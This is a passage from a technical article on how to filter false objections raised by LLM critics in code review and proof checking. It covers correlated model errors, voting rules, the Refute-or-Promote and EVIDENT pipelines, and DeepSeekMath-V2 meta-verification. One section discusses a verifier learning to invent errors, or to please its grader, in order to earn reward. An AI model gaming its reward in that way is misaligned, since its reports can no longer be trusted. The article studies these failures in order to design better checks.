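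A model that reported a nonexistent bug may accept it as real when it reviews the objection. Using another model helps only if that model makes different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. According to *Refute-or-Promote*, the figure is about 60%. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time.

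The overlap is greater between models from the same developer or with the same underlying architecture, which is a reason to choose a reviewer from another company. But it is also greater between more accurate models, so a team that chooses the best available model for each role will get less independence than it might expect.

The skill of the reviewer matters as well, and may matter more. Lu and colleagues tried different pairs of Llama models, showing them the code that affects the changed variables:

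| Critic | Validator | Faults found | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | None | 9 of 45 | 84.42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | 1 of 45 | 37.04% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 405B | 8 of 45 | 55.74% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | None | 14 of 45 | 87.81% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Llama 3.1 70B | 1 of 45 | 39.26% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Llama 3.1 405B | 9 of 45 | 75.37% |

As reviewer, the small model rejected almost every true objection, whichever model had made it. The large model, as reviewer, kept eight of the nine faults that the small one had found, and the number of changes with only false alarms fell from 32 to 21. A weak critic followed by a strong reviewer did nearly as well as the strong model in both roles, at lower cost. But the counts are small, and because all these models come from the same family, the experiment does not test whether combining models from different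 developers would help.

In *Refute-or-Promote*, Claude models approved work on libfuse, a library for building file systems, and Codex then reviewed it. Codex found mistakes in 3 of 19 proposed fixes and three bugs that the Claude models had missed. More Claude reviewers might have caught some of these too.

### Giving the reviewer tools

A reviewer without tools can judge only what it has been shown. One that can search the whole codebase can reject objections that the critic raised because it lacked context. Running the code can also settle questions that a reviewer would get wrong by reasoning alone.

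For example, the agents wrongly believed that OpenSSL was vulnerable to Bleichenbacher's attack, in which an attacker sends altered copies of an encrypted message and watches how the program responds. Decrypted messages should contain padding in a fixed format. If the response reveals whether the padding was valid, the attacker can gradually work out a secret.

Ten agents whose job was to check this finding, including a stronger model acting as arbiter, all confirmed it. They assumed that valid padding meant OpenSSL had recovered the real key, which is true for the original message but not for an attacker's altered copies. An altered copy that happens to have valid padding produces a wrong key, which then fails a later check. The attacker can't tell this failure from the one that invalid padding causes.

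A separate agent with no knowledge of the discussion compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The two cases with wrong keys returned identical values, so the attacker would learn nothing. An eleventh reader would probably not have helped, because the first ten had all made the same assumption.

Tools can also mislead a reviewer. In work on wolfSSL, another encryption library, a test appeared to confirm that the library leaked secret data, but the test had detected a value that it had computed itself. The operator then added a rule that tests must measure the target's behaviour, not their own side effects.

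### One vote or several

Taking a vote among several reviewers helps much less when they make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) models this with a standard formula. Let p be the accuracy of one judge and ρ the correlation between the judges' votes. For each case, draw a probability q that a judge gets it right from a beta distribution:

q ~ Beta(ps, (1 − p)s), where s = 1/ρ − 1

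The accuracy of the jury is the chance that most of its votes are right. Suppose that each judge is right 80% of the time. Five judges then have the following accuracy:

| Correlation between votes | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|
| 0 | 94.2% |
| 0.2 | 87.2% |
| 0.5 | 82.1% |

At a correlation of 0.5, four extra judges add only two percentage points. One way to lower the correlation is to vary the prompts and rating scales as well as the model. In tests on rating sentiment and toxicity, *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* found that groups of different models had less bias when these could vary too. It's unclear whether the same holds for judging bugs.

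A majority vote also can't correct a mistake that most judges make, and many judges are too agreeable. Jain and colleagues tested 14 judges on feedback that six models wrote about 366 incorrect programs by high-school students. People had labeled the feedback as valid or invalid. The judges usually approved more than 96% of the valid feedback, but most rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Their overall accuracy still looked good because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid.

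A harsh critic raises far more false objections. In the invented codebase with 36 true objections and 164 false ones, a judge with these rates would approve about 35 true objections and 123 false ones, raising precision from 18% to only 22%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strictest judge in the study, rejected 53.5% of the invalid feedback and approved 83.8% of the valid feedback. On the same list, its precision would be 28%. These models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well be stricter.

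Under a majority vote, the 14 judges rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues got better results from a minority veto, which rejects a piece of feedback if at least four judges call it invalid. This rejected 30.9% of the invalid feedback and kept 95.5% of the valid feedback. They chose the threshold of four using the labelled data, so another team would need its own labelled sample to choose a threshold.

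The veto is also less affected by missing verdicts. Under the majority rule, feedback needs eight votes of "valid" to pass, so a missing verdict counts as a vote against it, whereas the veto counts only explicit rejections. When the researchers used each rule to estimate how accurate the six feedback models were, repairing the missing verdicts cut the majority rule's largest error from 14.8 to 4.8 percentage points but hardly changed the veto's results.

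Several independent votes are different from several rounds of review. In the follow-up experiment, Song compared one review in a new session with a two-round version that included questions and answers. The second round raised recall from 53% to 61%, but precision fell from 30% to 20%. On average, it added 0.37 true findings and 3.24 false ones per piece of work. Song suggests that the model had already found the easy errors and made up others because the prompt asked for more.

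Song also ran three separate reviews and kept only the findings that at least two of them shared. This gave an F1 score of 0.393, compared with 0.376 for one review and 0.303 for the two-round version. The gain over a single review is small, and the vote drops any real error that appears in only one of the three reviews. As in the earlier experiment, the reviewers were searching for flaws. A second-stage reviewer that only rereads an objection doesn't need to find anything new, so an extra round might do less harm there.

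### Telling the reviewer to judge or to refute

One response to agreeable judges is to tell the reviewer to refute each objection. The reviewer will then probably reject more false objections but also more true ones, the reverse of what happens when a critic is told to assume that flaws exist. Lu and colleagues' validator was told to look for nitpicks and nonexistent problems. In their main test it lost between a sixth and nearly half of the faults that reached it, and in some other settings it lost most of them. The judges that Jain and colleagues studied lost few valid comments but let most invalid ones through. The two studies used different models and code, so the instruction can't explain the whole difference.

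A neutral instruction is simpler and lets the reviewer answer that it can't decide. Telling the reviewer to refute the objection makes more sense when false alarms do a lot of harm, or when a separate reviewer argues for the objection. It also works better if the reviewer has to point to the code that makes the objection false, such as a line that blocks the attack, rather than just argue that an attacker is unlikely to try it.

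### Refute-or-Promote

*Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a pipeline that combines most of these choices. One person used it for 31 days to look for defects in seven targets, including encryption libraries, compilers and the official standard for the C++ language. The final version has these stages:

1. **Search.** Several agents look for flaws in different parts of the target. Each has to say why its own finding might not be exploitable.
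2. **Stage A.** One agent argues that the flaw is real and two argue that it isn't. The two opponents see only the claim. The finding survives if neither can refute it from the code and the first agent can describe a plausible attack.
3. **Stage B.** Two agents argue for the finding and three against it. One opponent receives a full summary of the earlier work, another receives only the claim, and the third, a stronger model, receives selected parts.
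4. **Stage C.** The system tests the finding by running code, and other agents challenge its severity rating. They lowered the rating in eight of nine measured cases. A finding with a strong argument but no successful test can continue with a warning attached.
5. **Stage D.** A model from a different family receives a short summary and gives an independent critique.

The reviewers rejected about 79% of some 171 candidates, leaving about 36. Stage A rejected about 63% of the candidates, and Stage B rejected about 42% of the rest. Together, these rates account for roughly 134 of the 135 rejections. That leaves about one for later stages, which is hard to reconcile with the five or so credited to Stage D. The operator estimated the stage figures afterwards.

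The campaign led to four entries in the CVE list, the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities, though one was still under embargo. The C++ committee also accepted a correction to its standard. The OpenSSL false alarm came from an early campaign, before the operator made testing compulsory, and is the reason Stage C exists.

The pipeline also rejected a real vulnerability. In lcms2, a library that manages colours in images, an agent had found a calculation that could produce a number too large for the program to store. The reviewers unanimously decided not to report it because they believed an attacker would need a file of at least 174 MB to trigger the fault, and they saw no plausible way to deliver one. Another agent was later given the job of finding dimensions that would trigger the fault with a smaller file. It found a file of 4.8 KB, and the flaw became one of the four CVE entries.

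The reviewers had reasoned correctly from a false premise, much as in the OpenSSL case, and no opponent questioned the premise because they all had the same aim. Unanimous agreement was therefore unreliable both for accepting findings and for rejecting them. The paper suggests adding an agent that tries to revive any finding the others have unanimously rejected, but doesn't test this.

Nobody can tell from the campaign which parts of the pipeline are worth copying. A single expert operator chose the targets and could overrule the agents, and no one has independently replicated the campaign. The procedure changed as failures came to light, and the operator sorted the earlier rejections into the final stages afterwards. On the two targets where the finished procedure applied from the start, the reviewers rejected 25 of 30 candidates, or 83%. No experiments removed one stage at a time, so the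 separate effects of the mandate to refute, the restricted context and the different model family remain unknown.

The 79% is also only a rejection rate, so a pipeline that rejected everything would score 100%. Measuring the pipeline's recall would require checking the roughly 135 rejected candidates for real flaws, and the paper reports no such check. It documents one wrong rejection, the lcms2 vulnerability, which was found only because the operator overruled a unanimous verdict.

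## Checking objections to mathematical proofs

A program that gives the right output for every legal input has no bug of the kind that a failing input can show. A proof can reach a true conclusion and still be wrong. Take the theorem that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n, and suppose a student submits this proof:

1. n³ − n = (n − 1) × n × (n + 1), which is a product of three consecutive whole numbers.
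2. At least one of the three is even and one is a multiple of 3, so the product is divisible by 2 and by 3.
3. Any number divisible by a and by b is divisible by ab, so the product is divisible by 6.

The rule in step 3 is false. For example, 12 is divisible by 4 and by 6 but not by 24. The rule holds only if a and b have no common factor. But the theorem is true, so a critic can't find a counterexample to it by trying values of n. It has to find a counterexample to the step instead.

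Some faulty steps have no counterexample either. If step 3 had read only "so the product is divisible by 6", it would be true, and the only possible objection would be that the student hadn't explained why. Marro and colleagues' protocol allows a witness that points to a gap like this, but someone still has to decide whether the proof needs the explanation.

If a proof is written in a formal language such as Lean, a program can check every step and settle whether an objection is correct. Most proofs are in ordinary language, so objections to them usually go to a second-stage reviewer.

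### Critical errors and justification gaps

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, have their critic sort its objections into two kinds:

- **Critical error.** The step is false or doesn't follow. One example is concluding from A > B and C > D that A − C > B − D. This fails for 5 > 4 and 3 > 1, because 2 is not greater than 3.
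- **Justification gap.** The conclusion may be right, but the argument for it is incomplete. One example is swapping the order of a limit and an integral without showing that this is allowed.

After a critical error, the critic skips every step that relies on it but still checks independent parts of the proof, such as a separate case. After a gap, it assumes that the step's conclusion is true and continues checking. These rules stop one bad step from producing an objection to every later step. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out that one wrong assertion can leave the rest of an argument locally valid but globally unsound, so the later steps may contain no errors of their own.

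*ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes fatal errors, which invalidate the whole argument, from recoverable ones, which need only a small correction. The student's false rule is a critical error under Huang and Yang's definition, but it is probably recoverable, because adding "if a and b have no common factor" repairs it.

One of their examples has both a fatal error and a recoverable one. A model had to prove that the circle is the shortest smooth closed curve around a given area. It showed that a shortest curve would have to be a circle, but never showed that a shortest curve exists. The same reasoning would "prove" that 1 is the largest positive whole number, since every other n has a larger square and so can't be the largest. The missing existence proof is a fatal error, even though the theorem is true and so has no counterexample. The proof also used the wrong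 sign convention for curvature, which is recoverable.

### Meta-verification in DeepSeekMath-V2

A critic can learn to invent errors if its training rewards only the verdict. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese AI company DeepSeek dealt with this problem in November 2025, when it trained a model to write and check proofs. The critic, called a verifier, lists the problems in a proof and then scores it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw.

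Mathematicians scored a set of proofs on the same scale. The verifier's reward for its score was:

R_score = 1 − |its score − the mathematicians' score|

If a proof deserves a 0, a verifier that gives it a 0 gets the full reward, even if the error it describes doesn't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore added meta-verification, in which a second model, the meta-verifier, judges the verifier's analysis. It checks whether the reported problems exist and whether they justify the score. The researchers trained it on analyses that mathematicians had graded, and then multiplied the rewards:

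R = R_format × R_score × R_meta

R_format is 1 if the answer has the required layout and 0 otherwise. For a correctly formatted analysis of a proof that deserves a 0, the rewards are:

| The verifier's analysis | R_score | R_meta | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0, with a real fatal error | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score 0, with one real error and one invented error | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score 0, with only invented errors | 1 | 0 | 0 |
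| Score 1, with no errors reported | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Without meta-verification, each of the first three analyses would receive a reward of 1. If the researchers had averaged the two rewards instead of multiplying them, an analysis with only invented errors would still receive half marks for its score.

The last row shows a limit of the meta-verifier. Its instructions require it to accept an analysis that reports no defects, even if the proof has obvious errors. It looks for false objections and leaves missed errors to R_score. But R_score doesn't measure whether the verifier found every error, so an analysis that reports one of three fatal errors can still get the full reward.

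Adding meta-verification to the training raised the average quality of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores for proofs stayed as accurate as before. This suggests that the verifier invented fewer problems. However, the meta-verifier graded the analyses, and the verifier had been trained to get high grades from it, so some of the gain may come from learning what the meta-verifier accepts. Shao and colleagues don't report how mathematicians would have graded the same analyses.

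They also used meta-verification on the model that writes proofs, because it tended to rate its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The model must assess each proof it writes. The proof counts for 76% of the reward and the assessment for 24%, so a model that writes a worthless proof but correctly identifies its flaws earns 0.24, while one that rates the proof correct earns nothing.

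### Labelling proofs automatically

As the model's proofs improved, their errors became harder for people to find. Shao and colleagues replaced the human labels with this procedure:

1. The verifier analyses each proof n times, independently.
2. The meta-verifier checks each analysis that reports a problem m times. The analysis counts as valid if most of the checks confirm it.
3. A program looks at the analyses that gave the lowest score. If at least k of them are valid, the proof gets that score.
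4. If no analysis reports a valid problem, the proof gets a 1.
5. In all other cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to a mathematician.

Here are three invented proofs with n = 4, m = 3 and k = 2:

| Proof | Scores from the four analyses | Checks that confirm each reported problem | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 0.5, 1 | 3 of 3, 2 of 3, 1 of 3 | Gets a 0 |
| B | 0.5, 1, 1, 1 | 1 of 3 | Gets a 1 |
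| C | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 3 of 3 | Discarded or sent to a mathematician |

In Proof C, only one analysis finds the flaw. A single confirmed objection isn't enough to mark the proof as flawed, but it stops the proof from being marked as correct.

Running more analyses makes it more likely that at least one finds a subtle flaw. Suppose each analysis independently has a 30% chance of finding the flaw and the meta-verifier is always right. With n = 8 and k = 2, the procedure labels the proof as flawed 74% of the time, leaves it undecided 20% of the time and wrongly labels it as correct 6% of the time.

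This procedure completely replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues say that its labels agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks, but they give no figures.

### The IMO 2025 pipeline

Huang and Yang's pipeline needs no special training. They built it for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for high-school students, and one model plays every role:

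1. The model writes a solution and tries to improve it.
2. Acting as a verifier, it checks the solution step by step and writes a bug report.
3. In an optional step, it reviews the report and deletes any item that isn't a real problem.
4. It revises the solution using the report, and then goes back to step 2.
5. The pipeline accepts a solution that passes the verifier five times, and gives up on one that keeps having critical errors or major gaps.

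The pipeline solved five of the six problems from the 2025 contest with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. MathArena, a project that tests models on mathematics contests, independently ran it with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a contest for university students. The pipeline scored 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for the model alone.

These results show that the whole pipeline works, but not how much the review of the bug report contributes. Huang and Yang report no quantitative results on their verifier because testing it wasn't their main goal. After long use, they think it seldom misses a critical error. When it reports one, the error may not be critical, but the passage almost always needs some revision. It also reports gaps that a mathematician wouldn't consider gaps.

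False objections do less harm here than in most code review. If the model disagrees with an item in the report, it rewrites the passage to prevent the misunderstanding. This takes some extra computation but may make the proof clearer.

Requiring five passes makes a flawed proof less likely to be accepted. If the verifier missed a flaw in 20% of its readings, and the readings were independent, it would miss the flaw in all five only 0.03% of the time. But the same model wrote the proof, so it may miss the same flaw every time. *QED* (2026), which describes another system for writing proofs, reports that a model often missed subtle flaws in its own proofs even when it checked them in separate calls.

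### How often models misjudge proofs

Kong and colleagues collected 888 proofs that models had written for undergraduate and doctoral-exam problems, and had mathematicians judge each proof and mark its errors. They then asked 11 models to do the same. The table shows results for six of these models.

| Model | Valid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs accepted | Marks on invalid proofs when the explanation counts |
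|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest reasoning setting) | 21.1% | 26.7% | 55.1 of 100 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.9% | 29.4% | 55.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.1% | 35.0% | 50.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.0% | 51.0% | 39.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.6% | 62.1% | 35.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.8% | 61.3% | 32.0 |

For the last column, a model got no marks for accepting an invalid proof and between half and full marks for rejecting one, depending on how well its explanation matched the mathematicians' annotations. A separate model marked the responses using those annotations, and agreed with human markers 96.7% of the time.

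GPT-5.5 would have a precision of about 78% if half of the proofs were invalid. If only one proof in ten were invalid, the same rates would give a precision of 28%. Newer models may do better.

In Kong and colleagues' error analysis, the critic rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict. It treated customary omissions, equivalent wordings or harmless notation as serious errors. A second-stage reviewer that only checked whether a detail was missing would confirm many of these objections, so it must also check whether the detail matters. DeepSeek's meta-verifier similarly checks whether the reported problems justify the score.

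GPT-5.5 also accepted 112 invalid proofs. About two-thirds contained faulty reasoning, such as an unsupported leap or a circular argument, and 22% had structural errors, such as an incomplete argument. To find such errors, a reviewer often has to follow the whole proof instead of checking each line separately.

Across the 11 models, on a set of 31 problems, those that wrote better proofs were generally better at rejecting invalid ones (rank correlation 0.78). But the better provers also tended to reject more valid proofs, so their overall scores as verifiers were hardly better, and the best prover may not make the best reviewer.

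Kong and colleagues also trained a verifier, providing a small independent test of DeepSeek's idea. They rewarded one version only for correct verdicts and another for sound explanations as well. On 94 proofs not used in training, the second version rejected 72.1% of the invalid proofs, compared with 67.3% for the first, and accepted about the same share of valid ones. They measured this against mathematicians' verdicts rather than the meta-verifier's own grades. However, the gain is only a few proofs, and the model giving the rewards could see the mathematicians' annotations.

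Human labels contain mistakes too. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, read through objections that models had made to olympiad-level proofs with full marks from human graders. They sorted the objections by hand:

| Model | Critical error or serious gap | Minor error | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
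| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

A benchmark would count all 70 of these objections as false alarms. Of the 50 from the three stronger models, 27 pointed to serious errors that the graders had missed. The samples are small, and the researchers had an interest in showing that their method was better than its score. Even so, a team that measures a filter against human labels should reread the cases where a strong model disagrees with the labels.

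### One fatal defect or a majority

When several reviewers read the same proof, someone has to decide how many objections are enough to reject it. A majority vote is a poor choice when the flaw is subtle, because most reviewers will miss it and the vote will accept a flawed proof.

*Stellar Colosseum* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Google Research that develops long proofs in mathematics and computer science. Its reviewers look for counterexamples, circular arguments, misused theorems, extra assumptions and differences between the statement proved and the one required. The system then merges their reports. One concrete fatal defect is enough to reject the proof, however many reviewers approve it in general terms.

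Objections must be concrete because a rule that let any objection reject a proof would reject many sound ones. The next table compares three rules for eight independent reviewers, using invented numbers. Each reviewer has a 30% chance of finding the flaw in a flawed proof and a 10% chance of inventing one in a sound proof. The second-stage check confirms 90% of true objections and 10% of false ones.

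| The proof fails if | Flawed proofs rejected | Sound proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| At least five reviewers object | 6% | Under 0.1% |
| Any reviewer objects | 94% | 57% |
| Any objection passes the second-stage check | 92% | 8% |

The third rule keeps nearly all the benefit of the second and removes most of its false alarms. It also explains why DeepSeek's use of majorities avoids the usual weakness. In its labelling procedure, reviewers vote on whether a particular objection is true, and a reviewer who missed the flaw when reading the whole proof may recognise it when shown where it is.

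Huang, Tang and colleagues tested a version of the second rule. A model checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and the proof fails as soon as one check reports an error. On 1,000 olympiad-level solutions, this raised the share of flawed proofs that GPT-5-mini rejected from about 66% to 82% and lowered the share of sound proofs it accepted from 92% to 85%. In a separate comparison on 300 of the solutions, majority voting made almost no difference, however many votes they took. Kong and colleagues got a similar result when they required eight out of eight approvals from their trained verifier. The share of invalid proofs rejected rose from 77% to 85%, and the share of valid proofs accepted fell from 81% to 79%.

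Majorities can work better when reviewers vote on each step. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) had a model check solutions to mathematics problems 16 times and took a majority vote on every step. The labels matched the researchers' own on 89% of steps, compared with 76% for a single check. Verifiers trained on these labels did better than verifiers trained on labels from a meta-critique, where the model criticises and revises its own first check. Voting had an advantage in this comparison, because 16 checks take far more computation than one check and a revision.

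The best rule also depends on what happens to a rejected proof. Lin and colleagues used a majority rule to choose between two proofs of the same theorem, one that their system had produced with Gemini 3.1 Pro and one with Gemini 3.7 Flash. They had such a pair for each of 300 research-level problems, and each set was right about 55% of the time, according to an automated grader. Gemini 3.7 Flash wrote eight critiques of each Gemini 3.1 Pro proof. If it judged the proof correct in at least five, the researchers submitted that proof, and otherwise they submitted the other one. This raised the success rate to 71%, close to the 77% that a perfect choice would have achieved. Rejecting a proof because of one doubtful objection would make little sense here, since the alternative has a good chance of being wrong too.

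A rule that requires every reviewer's approval can also fail for technical reasons. *Viva La Vida* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) describes a system that worked on an open problem in coding theory and required GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to approve each proof. In 10 of 12 cases, the Claude reviewer returned an error or an answer that the software couldn't read. The software recorded these as rejections, so no proof could have passed, and nothing alerted the researchers. A filter should record a failed call as a missing verdict and try again.

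Gemini approved three proposed solutions to the open problem that GPT-5.4 rejected. If Gemini had been the only reviewer, the system would have announced a solution three times. No expert has judged these proofs, so GPT-5.4's objections remain unconfirmed.

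## Requiring proof before an objection is discarded

An evidence rule discards a true objection when the critic fails to prove it, and a second-stage reviewer discards one when it reasons badly. The reverse rule keeps an objection unless somebody shows that the flaw can't occur. It should discard far fewer true objections, but it also keeps every false one that nobody refutes.

A refutation has to cover every possible run of the program. A short argument was enough for the median of an odd list, but for larger programs researchers have tried program analysis, a way to work out what code can do without running it.

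They tested this on warnings from static analysers, which are programs that search code for likely bugs without running it, and not on objections from language models. The warnings in the main study are easy to check because each one gives the suspect line, the kind of error and the path dangerous data might take to reach that line.

The results may not apply to language-model critics. A critic's objection may be vague or point to the wrong line, and an objection to a real bug would then be discarded if the named line were proved safe. An objection about a missing requirement or a poor design doesn't describe an error that an analyser could rule out. Many static analysers also make mistakes because they skip details to save time, and a language model that reads the code can often spot what they skipped. The model may be worse at spotting another language model's mistakes because it may make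 the same ones.

### A check that lets a bug through

The main example in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* is a real bug in an Android sound driver. In simplified form, the code is:

```c
int items[16];

if (value[0] > 16)
    return ERROR;
int n = value[0];
for (int i = 1; i < n; i++)
    items[i] = value[i];
```

The user supplies `value`, a list of 64-bit numbers, and the first number sets the loop's limit. The array `items` has 16 elements, numbered 0 to 15. The code rejects any limit above 16, so the loop seems to stop at `items[15]`. A static analyser warned that the loop could write past the end of the array, but human reviewers and an earlier language-model filter dismissed the warning.

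They overlooked negative numbers. Suppose that the user sends −(2³² − 17), which is −4,294,967,279. This is less than 16, so it passes the check. The next line stores it in `n`, which has only 32 bits. The conversion keeps the lowest 32 bits, which here amounts to adding 2³²:

−4,294,967,279 + 4,294,967,296 = 17

The loop now runs from 1 to 16 and writes to `items[16]`, which is outside the array. If the user sends −(2³² − 100) instead, the limit becomes 100 and the loop writes 84 numbers outside the array.

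Someone who dismissed the warning could have cited the check as evidence. The line exists and limits the input, but it doesn't make the error impossible.

### How EVIDENT refutes a warning

EVIDENT, the system in that paper, leaves the decision to Frama-C/Eva, a static analyser that calculates a set of values wide enough to include everything each variable could hold. If none of those values causes the error, the error can't happen in the code that Eva analysed. Eva can't analyse a whole operating-system kernel this precisely, so a language model prepares a smaller program for it:

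1. A static analyser reports a warning, including the untrusted input, the dangerous line and the functions and lines that lead there.
2. The language model writes a harness, a small program that sets up the objects the driver needs and then calls the driver's real code. It can enter that code at any function on the reported route.
3. The harness gives each relevant numeric input the full range of its type. The model chooses where the input enters, but not which values it can take.
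4. EVIDENT runs three checks on the harness. If one fails, the model gets the error and a limited number of attempts to fix it.
5. Eva analyses the harness. EVIDENT discards the warning only if Eva rules out the reported error.

EVIDENT keeps the warning in all other cases, including when Eva runs out of time or the model can't write a harness that passes the checks.

The third step matters because Eva analyses the harness, not the original program. For the sound driver, a model might reasonably assume the limit lies between 0 and 16, because normal software sends only those values. Eva would then prove the loop is safe. That proof would be correct for the harness but wrong for the driver, where an attacker can send any number.

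The three checks target other ways a harness can hide a bug. The developers give an example of each from their own runs:

- **Input range.** The model gave an index its full range but then added a line that returned early if the index was too large. This removed the very values that mattered before the driver's code began.
- **Reaching the dangerous line.** The model built an object with the wrong layout. Eva hit an invalid memory access early on and never got to the dangerous line, so the lack of an alarm there meant nothing.
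- **Following the reported route.** The model left one function unconnected. The driver took a fallback route to the dangerous line and skipped part of the code that the warning was about.

The checks catch particular mistakes in the harness, but they don't prove that it preserves every behaviour that could trigger the bug. Some mistakes can leave a false alarm in place but can't hide a bug. For example, if the harness enters the code close to the dangerous line, it may skip checks that earlier functions make on the input, so Eva also analyses inputs that the real program would reject.

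### The test on 200 warnings

The developers tested EVIDENT on 200 warnings about Android kernel drivers, 40 of them real bugs and 160 false alarms. They compared it with two systems in which a language model makes the final decision.

One was BugLens, an earlier system by some of the same researchers, described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part II* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025). The model first assesses what harm would result if an attacker could set the suspicious value to anything. It then traces the value backwards, lists the checks it passes through, works out when each check can be bypassed, and determines whether the bug can still happen. The other was Codex, which could search the whole kernel source and could abstain. In a second version, the researchers told Codex to prioritize not missing bugs.

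All the results below are for GPT-5.5. The last column is calculated from the published counts. Before filtering, 20% of the warnings were real.

| Filter | False alarms removed (of 160) | Real bugs removed (of 40) | Share of the remaining warnings that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVIDENT | 102 | 0 | 41% |
| BugLens | 127 | 14 | 44% |
| Codex | 124 | 18 | 38% |
| Codex, told to avoid missing bugs | 123 | 11 | 44% |

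The filtered lists from all the systems have roughly the same precision. EVIDENT's list is longer, but it contains all 40 bugs, while BugLens's contains 26. EVIDENT still looks worst by overall accuracy, at 71%, the lowest of the four systems, because accuracy gives equal weight to a lost bug and a surviving false alarm.

EVIDENT leaves 39 more warnings to read than BugLens, and 14 of them (36%) are real. Reading them is therefore worthwhile if the break-even probability is below 36%. In the earlier example where false alarms hold up a release, the break-even probability was 55.6%, and none of the four lists would be worth reading without further filtering.

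When told to be careful, Codex discarded seven fewer bugs and removed only one fewer false alarm. It still discarded more than a quarter of the bugs. The instruction can make a model less likely to dismiss a warning, but it doesn't help when the model is confident and wrong.

With weaker models, EVIDENT removed fewer false alarms but still lost no real bugs. It removed 98 false alarms with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 94 with GLM-5.1 and 78 with GPT-5.4 mini. In six cases, one of these models failed to write an acceptable harness for a real bug, so EVIDENT kept the warning. BugLens lost 14, 17 and 4 bugs with the same three models. It lost few with GPT-5.4 mini mainly because it discarded few warnings of any kind, including only 28 false alarms.

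One false alarm shows why a weak model can be good enough for EVIDENT. A sound driver limited a count to 18 before using it to fill two 18-element arrays. In BugLens, GPT-5.4 mini found the limit and identified the need to compare it with the size of the arrays, but never did so and kept the warning. In EVIDENT, the same model only had to build the harness, and Eva made the comparison.

### Which restrictions matter

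The researchers also removed parts of EVIDENT to see what each contributed, again using GPT-5.5.

| Version | False alarms removed | Real bugs removed |
|---|---|---|
| The model chooses the input values, and nothing checks the harness | 116 | 9 |
| Inputs have their full range, but nothing checks the harness | 99 | 1 |
| Full-range inputs and checks, but the model makes the final decision | 98 | 4 |
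| Full EVIDENT | 102 | 0 |

Most of the protection against losing bugs comes from not letting the model choose the input values. The first version lost nine bugs, eight of them because the model had chosen too narrow a range. The narrow ranges also explain why that version removed more false alarms than any other. A filter that wrongly assumes well-behaved inputs will look more effective if evaluators don't count the bugs it loses.

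The three checks saved only one bug, which is weak evidence for their value, though they did catch the harness mistake that had hidden that bug. When the researchers applied the checks and repairs to the second version's harnesses, without starting again, EVIDENT kept all 40 bugs.

In the third version, GPT-5.5 was given the harness, Eva's results and the kernel source before it decided. It discarded four real bugs and removed four fewer false alarms than Eva alone, even though it could have used its knowledge of the code to dismiss false alarms that Eva couldn't rule out. For three of the four bugs, it was wrong about how C handles integers, which is also what made the sound-driver bug hard to see. Four bugs are too few to measure the harm precisely, but the model's judgement brought no offsetting benefit.

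With GPT-5.5, EVIDENT left 58 false alarms. In 22 of them, the relevant safety check was in the code, but Eva's analysis wasn't precise enough to use it. In another 21, the harness replaced a function with a simplified version that omitted a restriction the real one imposes. A more precise analyser or more complete models of the kernel could remove some of these false alarms without relying more on the language model's judgment.

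Each attempt cost about $0.50 in model use and took about ten minutes, most of it spent running Eva. Codex cost $1.20 per warning. Building the system is the larger expense, since it has about 18,800 lines of code, much of it specific to C and the Linux kernel. A team that wanted the same protection for a web application would have to find a suitable analyser and write its own models of the surrounding software.

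### How much to trust zero losses

A filter that loses no bugs in a sample of 40 may still lose some in use. If it loses each bug independently with probability r, the chance of losing none is (1 − r)⁴⁰. The largest r that leaves at least a 5% chance of this is:

(1 − r)⁴⁰ = 0.05

r ≈ 7.2%

The true loss rate could therefore be about 7%. All four language models were tested on the same 40 bugs, so the sample is 40 bugs, not 160.

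The calculation also assumes that the 40 bugs are a random sample of those the filter will be used on. But 39 came from one detector, SUTURE, and were all in two groups of drivers, while the other came from a detector called CodeQL-OOB. If the SUTURE bugs resemble one another, a filter that handles one may handle most of them, and the sample contains less information than its size suggests. The developers also wrote and debugged their checks on the same 200 warnings, though with harnesses from a model that they left out of the final test. Nobody has published a test of EVIDENT on warnings its developers hadn't seen.

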